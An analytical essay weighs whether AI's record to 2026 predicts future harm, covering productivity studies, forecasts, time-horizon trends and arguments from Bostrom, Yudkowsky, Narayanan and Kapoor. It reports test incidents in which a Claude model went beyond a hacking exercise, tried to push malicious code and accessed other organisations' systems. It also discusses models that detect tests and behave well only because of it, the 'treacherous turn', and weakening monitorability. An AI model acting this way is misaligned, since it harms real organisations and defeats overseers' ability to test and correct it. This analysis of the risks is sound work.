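Nobody yet knows whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm later. It came into wide use only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has so far done nothing comparable to the damage from leaded petrol. Some researchers expect it to resemble electricity, with accidents and abuses that ordinary policy can handle. Others expect much more capable systems to escape human control, and think they could kill everyone. The two groups disagree less about what has happened so far than about whether it helps predict what those later systems will do.

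### Benefits and incidents to date

AI has saved people time at work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk, so some of the delay may have moved to laboratory testing.

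People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

On the other side of the record, criminals have used AI for fraud and to make fake sexual images of real people, and families have sued developers over chatbots' alleged part in suicides. The incidents most relevant to losing control of AI happened during tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of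 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that this did no real-world harm.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes other cases that Anthropic had already found. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

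The four incidents are better compared with the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the scan flagged for signs of internet access than with all 481 million, because a model with no connection could not have broken into anything outside. Anthropic also used Claude to review the flagged transcripts, so the review may share some of the model's blind spots.

Some safeguards have clearly improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

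### Why some people are reassured

The Washington think tank ITIF argues in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* that electricity, motor transport and computing all brought serious problems but did far more good than harm. It traces AI's main ideas back to the 1930s and 1940s, and expects people to manage the risks by gradually improving rules and practices. It concedes that this history is "much less reassuring" if AI really is unlike any earlier technology.

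A technology that develops gradually can still have sudden effects, as CFCs did over Antarctica. The history ITIF cites is better evidence that societies cope with new technologies than that AI will bring no surprises.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because it doesn't depend on AI's record staying free of serious harm. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, since hospitals, banks and governments take much longer to reorganise their work than laboratories take to build a better model. They also expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, which leaves time to find its faults. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to limit failures and recover from them, and they think restricting AI to a few developers would reduce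 it.

Someone can agree that AI is a normal technology and still find history worrying. The skeletons of many early farmers show poorer nutrition and more disease than those of earlier foragers, and death rates rose in Britain's fast-growing industrial towns in the early nineteenth century. Later generations gained enormously from farming and industry, but many people who lived through the change did not. Vaccines and sanitation, by contrast, helped people almost at once. There have been too few such transformations to provide a useful base rate, whether for optimism or pessimism.

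### Why others are not

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a period in which people learn from experience that smarter AI is safer. Driverless vehicles crash and military drones hit the wrong targets. Engineers build more intelligent systems, and accidents become rarer. People who warned of disaster look foolish. Developers then test a very capable system in a closed environment and release it because it behaves well. But the system behaved well only because it understood that doing so would get it released, and it pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this change in behavior a "treacherous turn".

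Accidents would become rarer both in Bostrom's story and if AI were a normal technology. A falling accident rate therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is weak evidence about which view is right.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain where such goals might come from. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its outputs score well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People now make sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

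Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception by AI is an engineering problem, which developers can look for before and after release. They add that investigators can examine the inside of a model, and that better AI helps them do so. The researcher Rohin Shah makes another argument in an interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut the sceptics. He says AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and people will learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how it will fail.

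The incidents of 2026 fit Shah's expectation, because they did limited damage and led AISI and Anthropic to change how they run tests. They also fit the worry that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want.

The greatest weakness of Bostrom's argument is that good behaviour can never count against it. But researchers can test parts of it long before any disaster by checking whether models recognise tests, whether they behave differently when they do, and whether training can produce goals that ordinary testing misses.

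### Three mechanisms from the earlier cases

AI has changed even faster than social media did while keeping the same name. In 2022 ChatGPT answered questions in text. It now also offers agents, which use other software and work for long periods without supervision. Millions of harmless conversations with the first version are good evidence that a text chatbot seldom does its users sudden and obvious harm, but almost no evidence about what an agent might do with access to a company's accounts. For harms from agents with that access, q, the chance that the record would already show a real harm, is therefore close to zero.

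Wider use of AI could cause harms that limited use did not, as happened with CFCs. If one bank assesses loans with a faulty model, that bank loses money. If most banks use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. A record from the years when few banks used the model would not show this risk.

Dependence on AI can build up over time. Suppose a tenth of the employees who can do a job without AI leave each year, and their firm trains no replacements. After two years 81 per cent of them remain, and a breakdown in the AI is a nuisance. After fifteen years only 21 per cent remain, and the same breakdown could stop the firm from working. A firm that judged by the early breakdowns would have underestimated the harm from later ones. It could avoid this dependence by continuing to train people to do the job without AI.

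### Models that recognise a test

Lead behaved the same way in Kehoe's laboratory as in the street, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, as regulators exposed in 2015, but engineers had deliberately written software to detect those tests. A language model could learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

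AI models now often consider that they might be under evaluation. In AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model did so in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

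To see why this matters, let r be the chance that a dangerous model recognises a test and behaves well because of it. Let d be the chance that the test would expose the model otherwise. Then

*q = (1 − r) × d*

If d is 0.9 and a forecaster initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, a good test result affects that estimate as follows.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and hides (r) | q | Forecast after a good result |
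|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 12.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 18.5% |

AISI's 96 per cent is not an estimate of r, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to an estimate. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount the good results.

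Repeating a test helps if a dangerous model's lapses are independent. If q is 0.09 for each test, twenty independent tests would have an 85 per cent chance of exposing the model. Similar tests would help much less, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise them all.

A model that always treats its situation as a possible test might behave well all the time, which would be reassuring as long as it couldn't distinguish tests from real use. The danger would come in situations that no tester could convincingly fake, such as control of a country's power grid, and bad behaviour would do the most damage in those same situations.

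Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

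Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. The improvement would look the same in test results either way.

Using a second AI to monitor a model in real use avoids some of these problems. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

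### How quickly the record goes out of date

Developers also use the behavior of their earlier models to judge newer ones. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that experience with its previous models makes it unlikely that the newer ones have severe hidden faults in their goals. It acknowledges that this evidence is limited because models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and because models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

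METR measures one kind of change through a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is how long skilled people take to do the task, and the tasks are mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In early 2026, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* gave 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks by November, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

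At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, in a year, and about a hundred in two years. If a safety study takes a year to run and publish, the newest model by then can handle tasks about ten times as long as the studied model could. If some harm requires a full day of unsupervised work, it could not have appeared in the records of models that lost track of their task after an hour.

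The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

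Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times what OpenAI had measured on work inside the company, and 41 times what Google had measured on its own. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, a possibility Naam discusses. If he is right, the record of AI in ordinary work is still going out of date, but more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

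Models also remain weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Predictions and how they stand

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on world events. They spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse. Hardly anybody changed their mind, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives final median estimates of 20 per cent for the worried group and about 0.1 per cent for the sceptics.

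The groups did not differ much about what would happen by 2030. The worried group put the chance that AI would leave humanity much worse off within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. They disagreed more about how quickly the world could change and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. The researchers looked for questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer. The best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

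Since then, both sides have made predictions that people can check sooner.

| Prediction | Who tends to make it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will advance about as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027* | Worried | About three-quarters of that pace by July |
| AI will speed up AI research | Worried | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly for this reason |
| Models will learn to recognise tests | Worried | They often do; the effect on their behaviour is unclear |
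| Small failures will come before any disaster | Reassured | There have been small failures and no disaster |
| Ordinary engineering will make AI safer | Reassured | Safeguards are harder to bypass, but monitoring is becoming harder too |
| Complex work will still need people | Reassured | True where judgement matters; less and less true of coding |

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its co-authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), first found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own work, but they had published the predictions with numbers and dates, so others can repeat the exercise.

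Most forecasters erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he forecast a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September.

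AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to show the opposite. Only one of the five forecasts settled by August was correct. But the site collects the loudest predictions, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI can advance more slowly than the boldest claims predicted and still faster than most forecasters expected.

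Todd's results are a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. The results are weaker evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because the two groups in the 2023 study had mostly agreed about the near future. Rapid progress brings the conditions described in the argument for concern closer, much as rising sales of the soil gel would have, but it does not show that those conditions lead to disaster.

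The speed-up in AI research is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main estimate as progress being twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. He takes this estimate as a sign that AI may be able to improve itself without human help within a year, and expects that to go very badly.

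Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that this reading treats as one: whether AI will soon do all the work of AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He thinks the report is strong evidence for the first but only moderate evidence for the second. Some economists had expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent even a twofold speed-up. Davidson considers that view refuted, but he thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".
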